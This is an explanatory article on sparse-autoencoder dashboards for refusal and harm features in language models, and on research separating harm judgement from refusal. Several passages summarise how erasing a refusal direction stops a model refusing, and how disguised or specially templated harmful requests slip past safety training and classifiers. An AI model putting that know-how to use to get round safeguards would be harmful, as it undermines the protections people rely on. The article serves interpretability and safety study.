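# Feature-activation dashboards for refusal, harm and content filtering in language models: what they measure and how to check them

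## What a feature-activation dashboard shows

A feature-activation dashboard displays the internal state of a language model. It splits the numbers the model computes while processing a text into components called features, and shows which words activate each feature and how strongly. Most features have a short label, such as "refusal" or "content requiring moderation". Researchers use these dashboards to look inside a model for anything related to harmful requests or to refusal, which is when the model declines to answer. The dashboard does not show the content filter, a separate system that many services run on a model's inputs and outputs, even when a feature's label mentions moderation.

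Visitors read a feature's label first, but the label describes the model only indirectly. A second, smaller network produced the feature, somebody chose the texts on which to record its activations, and in most cases another language model wrote the label after seeing a few examples.

### Activations, and why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, these vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from a token's current vector and information from earlier tokens, then adds that result to the vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the token with the highest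 score is the most likely to come next.

An activation is the set of numbers in that stream at one layer for one token. GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and a stream 768 numbers wide, so a 20-token sentence yields 240 activations of 768 numbers each.

Few of those numbers, and few neurons (single units inside a layer), stand for just one concept. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a model needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping directions, and each neuron takes part in many of them. This is possible because, although at most 768 directions in a 768-dimensional space can all be at right angles to each other, far more can be nearly so.

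In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic compared features extracted from the company's large model Claude 3 Sonnet with the model's individual neurons. For each feature in a random sample, they looked for the best-matching neuron in all earlier layers. For 82% of the features, that neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less with the feature. They also read through 50 neurons by hand and found that a neuron typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

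### The sparse autoencoder

The tool that extracts the features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It has two halves. The encoder takes the activation $\mathbf{x}$ and computes a strength for every feature $i$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ and $b_i$ are numbers that the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. The decoder then adds up the feature directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector $\mathbf{c}$:

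$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity small, on average over many activations:

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes feature strength, weighted by $\lambda$, and so pushes most features to exactly zero on any given token. The objective has no term for harm, refusal or any other concept, so whatever meaning a feature has comes from someone's later interpretation.

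*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE variant called JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero unless its raw value passes a threshold that the SAE learns for that feature. JumpReLU also penalizes the number of active features rather than their total strength. Another variant, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. The choice of variant changes which weak activations a dashboard shows, but a feature's strength and direction are interpreted the same way.

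An example in two dimensions makes the parts concrete. Suppose a dictionary holds two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and that on some token their strengths are 1 and 2. With the constant vector at zero, the decoder gives

$$1 \times (1,\ 0) + 2 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (2.2,\ 1.6).$$

If the model's real activation was (2.3, 1.6), the reconstruction error is (0.1, 0). A dashboard shows the strengths 1 and 2 but omits the error.

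The two directions overlap, so projecting the activation onto each of them would count the shared part twice, giving 2.3 and 2.66. One encoder that works multiplies the activation by (1, −0.75) and subtracts 0.1 for the first feature, and multiplies it by (0, 1.25) for the second. This gives strengths of 1 and 2. Strengths of 1.1 and 2 would reproduce the activation perfectly, but the loss also penalizes strength. The loss is $3.1\lambda$ for the perfect reconstruction and $0.01 + 3\lambda$ for the encoder's, which is lower when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.1. Templeton and colleagues list this systematic underestimate, known as shrinkage, among the problems of their own SAEs.

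Real dictionaries are much larger and have larger reconstruction errors. The three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and these explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Dashboards can therefore miss up to 35% of the variance.

Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, so a feature belongs to one layer of one model. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* describes a single SAE trained on all layers at once. Its individual features were often active at only one layer for a given token, although the researchers had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on.

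### Reading a dashboard page: feature 8929 of GPT-2 small

Neuronpedia, Johnny Lin's open-source platform, hosts pages for tens of millions of features. Its guide, *SAE Features*, explains that each feature has its own page and an identifier made up of the model, the SAE and an index number. All three parts are needed because Neuronpedia hosts several SAEs for GPT-2 small alone, and the same index number refers to unrelated features in different SAEs.

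The page for feature 8929 at layer 1 of GPT-2 small is a useful example because a search for "refusal" could easily lead there. The feature comes from a set of 12 SAEs that Joseph Bloom released in February 2024 with the post *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Layer numbers start at zero, and this SAE reads the residual stream as it enters layer 1, after the first of the model's 12 layers has processed the text.

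The top of the page shows two labels for this feature, each with the name of the model that generated it. The GPT-3.5-turbo label describes the feature as instances of the word "refusal". The GPT-4o-mini label adds related notions of unwillingness or reluctance. The labels differ on whether the feature represents a word or a broader set of ideas, and the page does not show which is right. A label is a hypothesis that a researcher can test on new text.

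The top-activating texts are the main evidence for a feature's label. They are the passages from a large sample on which the feature activated most strongly, with each token shaded by activation strength. Because they show only the strongest activations, they can make the feature's meaning look narrower than it is. Templeton and colleagues therefore collected random examples from bands of strength between the maximum and zero, as well as the top 20 texts for each feature. The strongest activations of their Golden Gate Bridge feature were essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones were also on references to similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions.

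The next item is the activation histogram, a bar chart of how often the feature takes each non-zero strength. Readers can use it to judge whether a value of, say, 3 is ordinary or extreme for this feature. The density beside it is the share of tokens on which the feature is active. For feature 8929, the density is 0.008%, or about 250 of the 3.1 million tokens in the page's 24,576 texts of 128 tokens each.

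Two lists of output words follow, under the headings "positive logits" and "negative logits". The software makes them by passing the feature's direction straight to the model's final step and recording which tokens' scores go up and which go down. The most promoted words for feature 8929 are "refusal" (1.33), "unwillingness" (1.03), "hesitation" (0.97) and "reluctance" (0.88). The list also includes "yip" and "adherence" (0.85) a little further down, and "adherence" fits the label poorly. The suppressed list begins with the fragments "estern" and "arya" and has no visible theme.

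People usually give these lists too much weight when the feature is in an early layer. The calculation skips every layer between the feature and the output, which here means eleven layers. GPT-2 also uses the same table of vectors to turn words into numbers at the start and numbers into words at the end. An early-layer feature that only detects the word "refusal" will therefore tend to have "refusal" among its promoted words, whether or not the model is about to write it.

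The last part is the source dataset, the text on which the software recorded the feature's activations. For this page it is OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. According to Hugging Face's *GPT2 Small SAEs*, each SAE was also trained on 300 million tokens from this collection. The text is ordinary web prose, which includes people refusing orders, medical treatment or requests for comment.

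OpenAI trained GPT-2 small to predict the next token of web text and gave it no safety training. The model never learned to decline harmful requests, so none of its features can be the mechanism for doing so. The label "refusal" on this page refers to the English word, and perhaps some of its neighbours. On a page for a modern chat model, the same label might refer to either the model's own refusals or the word.

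Newer pages come closer to the setting that matters for safety. One Neuronpedia page covers a feature from layer 40 of the chat-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The page uses 238,145 chat texts of 512 tokens each, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the label. But the feature's promoted words, which include "Resolved" and "tidy", hardly suggest a topic, and its density is listed as 0.000%. If that figure is rounded, the feature could be active on anywhere from zero to about 600 of the roughly 122 million tokens.

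### Directories and live displays

A directory page, such as the one for feature 8929, gives a precomputed description of how the feature behaves over a fixed body of text. With a live display, the user supplies a text, the model processes it, and the display shows which features are active on each token.

He and colleagues show a display of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model from Alibaba. They gave the model a harmful request together with a reply that refuses it, ran the SAE over the reply's tokens, and drew a grid with one row per feature, one column per token, and colour indicating activation strength. They kept only features that were active on at least five tokens. The grid shows whether a feature was active at the apology, at the word for the forbidden activity, or throughout the reply. A directory page lacks these details because it was not made from this reply.

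Neuronpedia offers both a directory and a live display. Visitors can test any feature on their own text, or run a text through a model and search for the features that respond most. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) demonstration focuses on safety-relevant features in Gemma 3 27B. The labels in a live display come from a directory. If the directory's texts were web pages and the live text is a conversation, the label describes the feature's behaviour in a different setting.

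### Amplifying and ablating a feature

Both kinds of display show correlation, that is, that a feature was active when certain text was present. To learn whether a feature affects the model's output, researchers change it while the model runs and see what changes. They can amplify the feature (raise its strength artificially) or ablate it (set it to zero).

In the two-dimensional example, ablating the second feature subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the activation and leaves (1.1, 0). Amplifying the feature from 2 to 4 gives (3.5, 3.2). Both results still contain the error of (0.1, 0), because Templeton et al. edit only the part of the activation that the SAE reproduces and leave the rest unchanged. Hussein et al. describe a simpler version that feeds only the edited reconstruction to the model, which would give (1, 0) and (3.4, 3.2). This version drops the error, so it alters the model slightly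 even when no feature is edited. He et al. skip the encoder at this step and add a chosen multiple of the feature's direction to the activation, so the final strength depends on how active the feature already was.

Changing a feature's activation can show how the feature affects the model's output, which a label based only on example texts cannot. In an example unrelated to safety, Templeton and colleagues found a feature that responded to bugs in code in several programming languages but not to typing errors in English prose. These texts suggested that the feature detected bugs. When the researchers forced its activation up on correct code, Claude produced an error message for a bug that was not there. When they forced it strongly negative on faulty code, Claude predicted the output that the program would have had without the bug.

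Ablation also shows that the most active features on a live display need not be the ones that most affect the output. Templeton and colleagues had Claude complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and ablated each active feature in turn. The features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five with the largest effect on the answer, "Sacramento", but ranked 97th and 70th by strength of activation over the sentence. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. This is one example, which they call somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that someone who sorts a display by strength and reads only the first ten rows can miss features that strongly affect the answer.

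A linear probe can find a meaningful direction without a dictionary. It is a simple classifier trained directly on activations, using labelled examples of what it should detect, such as harmful and harmless requests. People choose a probe's concept before training it, but name an SAE's features only after training. Templeton and colleagues made a few very simple probes by subtracting the activations on negative examples from those on positive ones. They could not interpret any of these probes from its top-activating texts, and in most cases they could not steer the model with them. But they used only a handful of examples for each probe, and they say the result does not count against probes in general.

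### The safety-relevant features of Claude 3 Sonnet

Much of the interest in safety labels goes back to this same May 2024 work, which extended SAEs from small research models to a commercial one. Templeton and colleagues reported features for insecure code, backdoors, slurs, bias, flattery, deception, power-seeking, scam emails and biological weapons. Amplifying several of these features changed Claude's behaviour in the matching direction.

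The researchers gave Claude a question about making an illegal drug and estimated how much each active feature contributed to a reply that begins "I cannot". The feature with the highest estimated contribution was a general one for harm, active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. Because this feature appears to be about the topic of the request, a search for the label "refusal" might have missed it.

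Templeton and colleagues attached warnings to these findings, and the warnings still hold. They distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying, and a feature for lies shows only that the model knows about them. Any model trained on a wide range of text will have features for betrayal and killer robots. An active feature also doesn't show what the model is using it for. When somebody asks Claude about itself, features for dangerous AI become active, and one innocent explanation is that the model uses them to explain that it is trained to be harmless. Templeton and colleagues also state that they had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety.

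Another limitation was that neither the text used to train the SAEs nor the text searched for examples contained conversations in the format Claude uses with its users, the format in which it refuses requests.

### Open collections in 2026

Anthropic's features come from a closed model. Outsiders can compute activations only for models whose weights they can download, and trained SAEs already exist for a number of these. The table is based on a comparison by He and colleagues. In it, MLP is the part of each layer that processes each token separately, and attention is the part that moves information between tokens.

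| Collection | Models | Where the SAEs read | Features per SAE | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | residual stream, attention, MLP | 32K, 128K | SlimPajama (public) |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | residual stream, attention, MLP | 16K to 256K | proprietary |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | residual stream, attention, MLP | 16K to 256K | proprietary |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3, Qwen3.5 | residual stream | 32K to 80K | proprietary |
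| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | chat-tuned Qwen3 | residual stream, attention, MLP | 16K, 65K | FineWeb-Edu (public) |

For work on refusal, the main question about each row is whether its SAEs fit a chat-tuned model, since a model generally learns to refuse during that tuning. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) provides tools for the chat versions of Gemma 3 and lists the study of refusal mechanisms and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety training) among their uses. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe its SAEs, which cover every layer of models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, members of the same team add that they tuned a copy of each base-model SAE further for the chat version. They also say that they have given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, though their collection is the largest open one.

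Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers newer models, and its developers present it as a tool for building models as well as inspecting them. He et al., also at Alibaba, describe it as a collection for base models and give this as a reason for making their own collection for the chat versions. Their collection is less complete than the table suggests. For Qwen3-8B, the largest of the three models, it covers only the residual stream of layers 0 to 8.

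Neuronpedia displays the first four of these collections and many smaller ones, including SAEs for the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 4. Visitors can search 50 million features and other directions by the wording of their labels or by their response to text the visitor types in.

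## Deciding what a safety label should refer to

A search for "refusal" among 50 million labelled features may turn up features for the English word, for dangerous subjects, for apologies, and for a chat model's internal state just before it declines a request. Anyone who wants to use one of these features first has to decide what its label should refer to. Otherwise no test can show that the label is wrong, because an activation on almost any alarming text will seem to fit it.

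### Five things that one label can blur

A label such as "refusal" or "content requiring moderation" might refer to any of these:

- A harmful topic in the text. A feature for this should be active on any passage about, say, poison, including a news report in which nobody asks for anything.
- The model's judgement that a request is harmful. "Judgement" means only that something in the activations separates harmful requests from harmless ones, even when the topic is the same.
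- The model's decision to refuse. A feature for this should track whether the model goes on to decline, whatever the reason.
- The wording of a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't". A feature for this should also be active when a character in a novel turns down an invitation.
- A content filter outside the model. No feature can stand for this directly, because the model's activations on a given text are identical whether the operator switches the filter on or off.

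Two requests show how these differ. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B how to run a laboratory experiment on the effect of a new bacterium. The model answered with an outline of the steps and advice to follow strict safety protocols. In the second request, which is hypothetical, a user asks a text-only model to transcribe an attached recording, and the model replies that it can't process audio.

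| Possible referent | Question about bacteria | Request for a transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful topic | present (infection, pathogens) | absent |
| Judgement of harm | probably absent | absent |
| Decision to refuse | absent | present |
| Wording of a refusal | absent, apart from some cautions | present |
| Content filter | might block the question anyway | would probably let it through |

The entry "probably absent" is a guess based on the model's helpful answer, and models sometimes answer requests that their activations mark as harmful. A typical test request, such as one for help with a burglary, puts "present" in all of the first four rows, so a researcher who collects only such requests cannot tell those four rows apart.

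Even people reading a model's replies find it hard to separate the decision to refuse from the wording. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) had three people mark replies to 450 test prompts as refusals or not, and the three disagreed on about 11% of the replies. One prompt asked how to annihilate the bed bugs in a house. The model wrote that, as an AI, it couldn't give specific pest-control advice, then offered general information and resources. WildGuard, an automatic classifier, counted this as a refusal, but the annotators were split. On the replies where all three people agreed, WildGuard matched them 96.3% of the time and a search for stock phrases matched them 90.0%. Anyone comparing a feature with "the decision to refuse" therefore first needs a rule for classifying partial answers.

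### "Harm boundary" and "policy guard"

"Harm boundary" and "policy guard" are names that someone gave to features, although they sound like machine parts. Unlike reconstruction error, neither is a defined quantity, so two people could give the same name to different features without either being wrong. Such names can be tested only if they come with predictions.

A "harm boundary" feature must separate pairs of requests that share a topic and most of their words but differ in whether an answer would do harm. To test this, the researcher would fix a threshold, then check on new pairs that the feature's activation is above it for the harmful request and below it for the harmless one. Activation should also be low on a harmless request that the model wrongly refuses, and high on a harmful request that it wrongly answers. If the feature were equally active on the bacteria question and on a request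 to make a pathogen deadlier, it would fail as a harm boundary, though it might still be a good topic feature.

If a feature is labelled "policy guard", its activity should predict refusals that rest on rules, and it should be inactive when the model declines for lack of ability or information. "Guard" also implies an effect, so ablating the feature should reduce rule-based refusals without affecting the refusal to transcribe audio. "Policy" implies that the feature tracks a particular set of rules, which few features are likely to do. For example, if a company's rules forbid advice on drug doses but allow detailed discussion of historical weapons, a policy feature would have to be active for the first and inactive for the second. If the feature tracks harmfulness in general, "harm" is the more accurate label. If "policy guard" means the external filter, the label can be tested by comparing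 the feature's activity with the filter's decisions on the same texts, though even a perfect match would only be a correlation.

### The single refusal direction

The best-known result on refusal made these distinctions look unnecessary. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that, in a wide range of open chat models, refusal depends on a single direction in the residual stream. According to the summary by Lee, Breck and Arditi, erasing this direction from a model's activations stopped it from refusing, and adding the direction made it refuse. The direction is a difference between two averages, taken at one layer and one token near the end of the prompt:

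$$\mathbf{r} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Lee, Breck and Arditi infer a rough three-stage mechanism. Early and middle layers compute whether to refuse, middle layers write the result along the refusal direction, and later layers turn a strong signal there into refusal text. These stages correspond loosely to judgement, decision and wording. They say the beginning and end of the process remain poorly understood.

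The formula does not separate those stages. Suppose an activation held just two numbers, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. A harmful request that the model refuses would be at (1, 1), and a harmless one that it answers would be at (0, 0). Their difference, (1, 1), mixes harmfulness with refusal. Separating them requires cases where the two differ, such as a harmless request that the model refuses, at (0, 1), or a harmful one that it answers, at (1, 0). Much of the later research depends on collecting such cases.

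Lee, Breck and Arditi instead looked for earlier features that feed the refusal direction. They ranked the features at layer 5 by how much raising each one would strengthen the refusal direction at layer 15. For the bacteria question, the top five included features labelled as infectious diseases, medical care and apocalyptic events. Another was labelled as protests and law enforcement, but in its top texts it responded mostly after words about death. When they amplified the infectious-disease feature, the model, which had previously answered the question, refused it and cited a potentially dangerous pathogen.

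A topic feature can therefore cause a refusal without being a refusal feature. However, the ranking reflects the effect that strengthening a feature would have, so a highly ranked feature may be inactive on the prompt. For a question about hugging someone, the highest-ranked feature was for sexual content. The study used three handwritten prompts and one arbitrarily chosen layer of one small model, which is enough to show that such features exist but not how common they are.

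### Harm features and refusal features

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) divided features in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B into "refusal" and "harm" groups without using the features' labels. For each of seven categories of harmful request, including fraud and physical harm, they took the features whose directions lie closest to the refusal direction and kept those with the largest estimated effect on how the reply begins. They classed the features that appeared in all seven sets as "refusal" features, seven in Gemma and ten in Llama, and the rest as "harm" features.

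To find out whether one group drives the other, Yeo and colleagues suppressed the harm features and measured the drop in the refusal features as a share of their original strength:

$$\text{suppression rate} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

The rate was 0.48 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama, so the refusal features lost about half their strength. Suppressing a random set with a hundred times as many features gave rates of 0.05 and 0.19. The probability that the reply would begin with "I", as in "I cannot", also fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random sets.

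This is good evidence that harm features come before refusal features and partly control them. The result is clearer for Gemma, since in Llama the random features produced more than a third of the effect. The two groups are also less distinct than their names suggest, because Yeo and colleagues chose both for closeness to the refusal direction. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles. The average was 0.23 for the refusal features and 0.19 for the harm features. A feature that represents a dangerous topic but is unrelated to refusal would probably not be in either group.

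Some of the mismatched cases are harmful requests in disguised wording. Yeo and colleagues took disguised requests that the models had answered and compared them with plainly worded versions that the models refused. In Llama, the disguise weakened the refusal features by 40% but the harm features by only 10%. The separation was less clear in Gemma, where the figures were 73% and 49%. Yeo and colleagues point out that SAE features tend to respond to particular words, which disguised requests avoid. Some of the "harm" features may therefore be closer to topic detectors than to a judgement about the request.

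Few of these features would turn up in a search for "refusal". One refusal feature in Llama has the automatic label "references to advertising and promotional content", and another has a label about violence and the consequences of conflict. Yeo and colleagues therefore test a feature's effect before they consider its label.

### Where the model registers harm and where it registers refusal

The token at which a feature is read also matters. Chat software wraps a user's message in a template, which puts a few fixed tokens between the message and the reply. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the last token of the message with those at the last token of the template, using the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

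At each position, they computed one average over harmful requests that the model refused and another over harmless requests that it answered. They then gave any other activation $\mathbf{h}$ a score for which average it resembled more:

$$s(\mathbf{h}) = \cos(\mathbf{h},\ \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(\mathbf{h},\ \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

A positive score means that the activation is closer to those of the refused harmful requests. At the end of the message, harmful requests that the model answered scored as harmful on average, and harmless requests that it refused scored as harmless. The pattern reversed at the end of the template, where the scores followed whether the model refused rather than whether the request was harmful. In Llama 2, this reversal appeared only in later layers.

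The score that Zhao and colleagues calculate at the end of the message measures similarity to two averages, and their datasets determine which requests count as harmful. They call the score the model's belief about harmfulness, but it can be calculated without assuming that it represents a belief.

Zhao and colleagues also derived a direction at each position. On Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either direction to the activations could make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show how the two differ. The researchers therefore added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. This made the correct answer sound like agreement for a harmful request and like refusal for a harmless one. For a harmless request, such as how to "kill" the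 lights in a room, the correct answer was "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to flip the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The test separates judgement from refusal well, but it cannot separate the decision to refuse from the wording. A direction that only made words such as "No", "sorry" and "cannot" more likely would give the same result. Subtracting the refusal direction tended to produce "Certainly" even when the request was harmless, which fits the wording explanation at least as well as the decision explanation. Zhao and colleagues describe the information in the refusal direction as surface-level.

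Zhao and colleagues also compared the harmfulness score, which is computed from Qwen2's own activations, with Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. On harmless requests that Qwen2 had refused, the score was right for 91.6% and Llama Guard for 50.0%. On harmful requests that had got past Qwen2's safety training inside a specially written template, the score was right for 53.5% and Llama Guard for 91.4%. An active harm feature and an external filter's verdict are therefore poor guides to each other.

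Some filters take features as their input. Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, trained an SAE on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and wrote rules that block a request when enough features pass a threshold. All 134 features they classed as meaningful responded strongly to several categories of harm. A rule that blocked a request when any one of these features passed its threshold caught 93% of the harmful requests, but it also blocked 91% of the harmless ones. Their best rule, which required eight features to pass on the same token, caught 79% of the harmful requests and blocked 22% of the harmless ones. In a system like this, the filter is the rule, and one active feature is very weak evidence that the rule would block a request.

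### Eleven kinds of refusal

The studies above concern refusals of harmful requests, but the model that couldn't transcribe audio refused for a different reason. Joad and colleagues assembled prompts for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, a broader term for replies that don't simply do what the user asked. The kinds fall into four groups.

| Group | Kinds of prompt |
|---|---|
| Safety and content policy | general safety (two datasets), hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice |
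| Limits of ability | tasks the model can't perform, questions that treat it as a person |
| Missing information | incomplete requests, indeterminate requests |
| Over-refusal | harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |

For each of the 11 kinds of prompt, Joad and colleagues averaged the activations on 32 prompts just before the reply begins, and subtracted the average for 32 benign prompts. In the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the resulting directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, but some pairs fell well outside that range. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes had a similarity of 0.92. One of the general safety directions had a similarity of 0.13 with the direction for incomplete requests, and the directions for over-refusal and incomplete requests were almost at right angles, at −0.06. Repeating the calculation with other prompts of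 the same kind gave average similarities of at least 0.95, so small samples don't explain the differences. Subject matter alone doesn't explain them either, because each kind covered many subjects, and politics and law appeared in all 11.

A cosine similarity near 0.5 can arise even if two kinds of refusal have nothing in common beyond their distance from the same benign prompts, so the middling similarities don't prove a common element. Ten of the 11 directions start from the average of benign prompts in one shared pool. If that average and the averages for two kinds of refusal were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The two directions would then meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5.

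Features give better evidence for a common element. For each of the 11 kinds of refusal, Joad and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on benign prompts that the model answered. They kept the top 1,000. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 features were on all 11 lists, and others were on only one or a few. They describe this as a shared core of refusal features with a tail of specialised ones, for example for legal disclaimers or for short replies saying that the model doesn't understand.

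The size of that core is probably an overestimate, because a list of 1,000 features is long for a single token position and those near the bottom may barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. Joad and colleagues use the long lists only to measure overlap, and use the top ten features when they intervene on the model. Their amplification results support some shared mechanism, since strengthening any of the 11 directions made refusals more common on both harmful and benign prompts, though the reasons given in the replies varied.

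Refusals of harmless requests complicate this account. Subtracting the average for harmless requests that the model answers from the average for those it refuses should isolate refusal, because both groups are harmless. In the two-number example above, this direction would be (0, 1), and its cosine similarity with the usual direction, (1, 1), would be 0.71. Joad and colleagues measured a similarity of about 0.10. They conclude that the usual "refusal direction" is specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless requests, not a general axis of refusal.

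That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' finding that, by the end of the template, wrongly refused harmless requests resemble refused harmful ones. The two studies used different models and layers. Refusals of harmless requests are also scarce, and the direction Joad and colleagues derived from them was less stable than the usual one. Settling the question requires running both analyses on the same model. Until then, anyone who reports a refusal direction should state which two sets of requests they used to derive it.

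### One feature with a harm label and a capability label

Joad and colleagues also had GPT-4 label the features most associated with refusal. For each feature, they collected the 20 prompts with the highest activations, marked the tokens where the feature was strongest, and asked for a label and a description. GPT-4 then grouped the features and refined the labels. They did this on a mixture of all the datasets and again on individual categories, so the same feature could receive several labels.

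| Feature | Prompts used for labelling | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 550 | mixture of all datasets | Commissioned public-harm communications |
| 550 | tasks beyond the model's ability | Unsupported modality request |
| 7137 | mixture of all datasets | Missing-input/external-content requests |
| 7137 | help with crimes | Malware and doxxing requests |
| 7137 | tasks beyond the model's ability | Translate/Transcribe Attached Media |

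Joad and colleagues take this to mean that such features respond to context and are not detectors for one fixed category. A simpler explanation could also be true. If every prompt in a dataset asks for help with a crime, the 20 strongest examples for any feature will be about crime, and a labeling model given only those examples will write a label about crime. Feature 7137 might respond to something all these prompts share, such as a demand for material the model won't provide, and none of its three labels would show that.

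Any "refusal" label based only on harmful requests that the model refused has the same weakness. On those texts, a feature for the topic, the judgement of harm, the decision to refuse or the apology would produce equally convincing examples. The texts also need to include refusals without harm, such as the transcript request, and harm-related topics without refusal, such as the bacteria question, before the label can distinguish between these features. Otherwise, someone who knew feature 7137 only by its label from the crime prompts might see it active on the transcript request and report that the model had mistaken an audio file for a request to write malware.

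## Choosing the autoencoder and finding candidate features

A search can find a refusal feature only if the SAE contains one, and SAEs trained on the same model can differ widely in the concepts they cover. Researchers therefore choose an SAE first, then look for candidate features, usually by comparing each feature's activity on two sets of texts that ideally differ only in the concept of interest. With 16,384 or more features to compare, some will appear to track the concept even if they don't.

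### Six choices that shape the dictionary

The first criterion for choosing an SAE is the model it was trained on. For refusal, this should be the chat-tuned model, because an SAE trained only on the base model could not have learned features for internal states that arise after chat tuning.

The second choice is the layer. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for safety features in the chat model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They compared SAEs at layer 17 of 36 because they expected the middle layers to hold abstract concepts. Joad and colleagues instead picked layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B by testing on a separate set of prompts. SAE quality also varies with depth. When He and colleagues replaced Qwen3-1.7B's activations with SAE reconstructions, the model kept most of its performance at layers 0 and 1, lost much more at layers 2 to 4, and did better again in the later layers.

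Within a layer, an SAE can read the residual stream or only the MLP's output. A concept missing from the MLP's output may still be in the residual stream because an earlier layer added it.

The third choice is which token positions to read. Joad and colleagues read features just before the reply. They point out that these features describe the model's state as it commits to a response, and that earlier positions may show more of what the request itself activated. Reading every token avoids the choice but gives each feature many more chances to be active for unrelated reasons.

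The fourth choice is the text used to train the SAE. He and colleagues used educational web pages, which probably contain few harmful requests or chatbot refusals. Weng and colleagues used requests and responses about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism. Because safety data are scarce, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained an SAE on 100 million tokens of general text and then on a smaller safety dataset. Their SAE takes its input from the activations of a reward model, which scores replies during the training of a chat model.

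The last choices are dictionary size and sparsity. A larger dictionary can represent rarer concepts but tends to split common ones into more features. Sparsity here means the number of features active per token. Shi and colleagues allowed 64, while He and colleagues trained SAEs with targets of 80 and 160. The right number for safety features isn't obvious, and the usual measures of SAE quality can favor the wrong one.

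### Better reconstruction, fewer safety features

Weng and colleagues tested this using SAEs with 20,480 features each, ten for each of the 2,048 numbers in an activation. Each SAE had a fixed number of features active on every token. The researchers counted the features that passed a filter for their four safety subjects.

| Where the SAE reads | Active features per token | Squared reconstruction error | Rise in prediction loss | Safety features |
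|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 20 | 0.0346 | 0.124 | 366 |
| MLP output | 200 | 0.0191 | 0.069 | 1,160 |
| MLP output | 500 | 0.0125 | 0.048 | 775 |
| MLP output | 1,000 | 0.0061 | 0.020 | 264 |
| MLP output | 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Residual stream | 200 | 0.0858 | 1.095 | 505 |

The rise in prediction loss measures how much worse the model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. On the MLP output, both measures of reconstruction improved at every step, but the number of safety features peaked at 200 active features and then fell to zero, so choosing the SAE with the best reconstruction would have left no safety features to work with.

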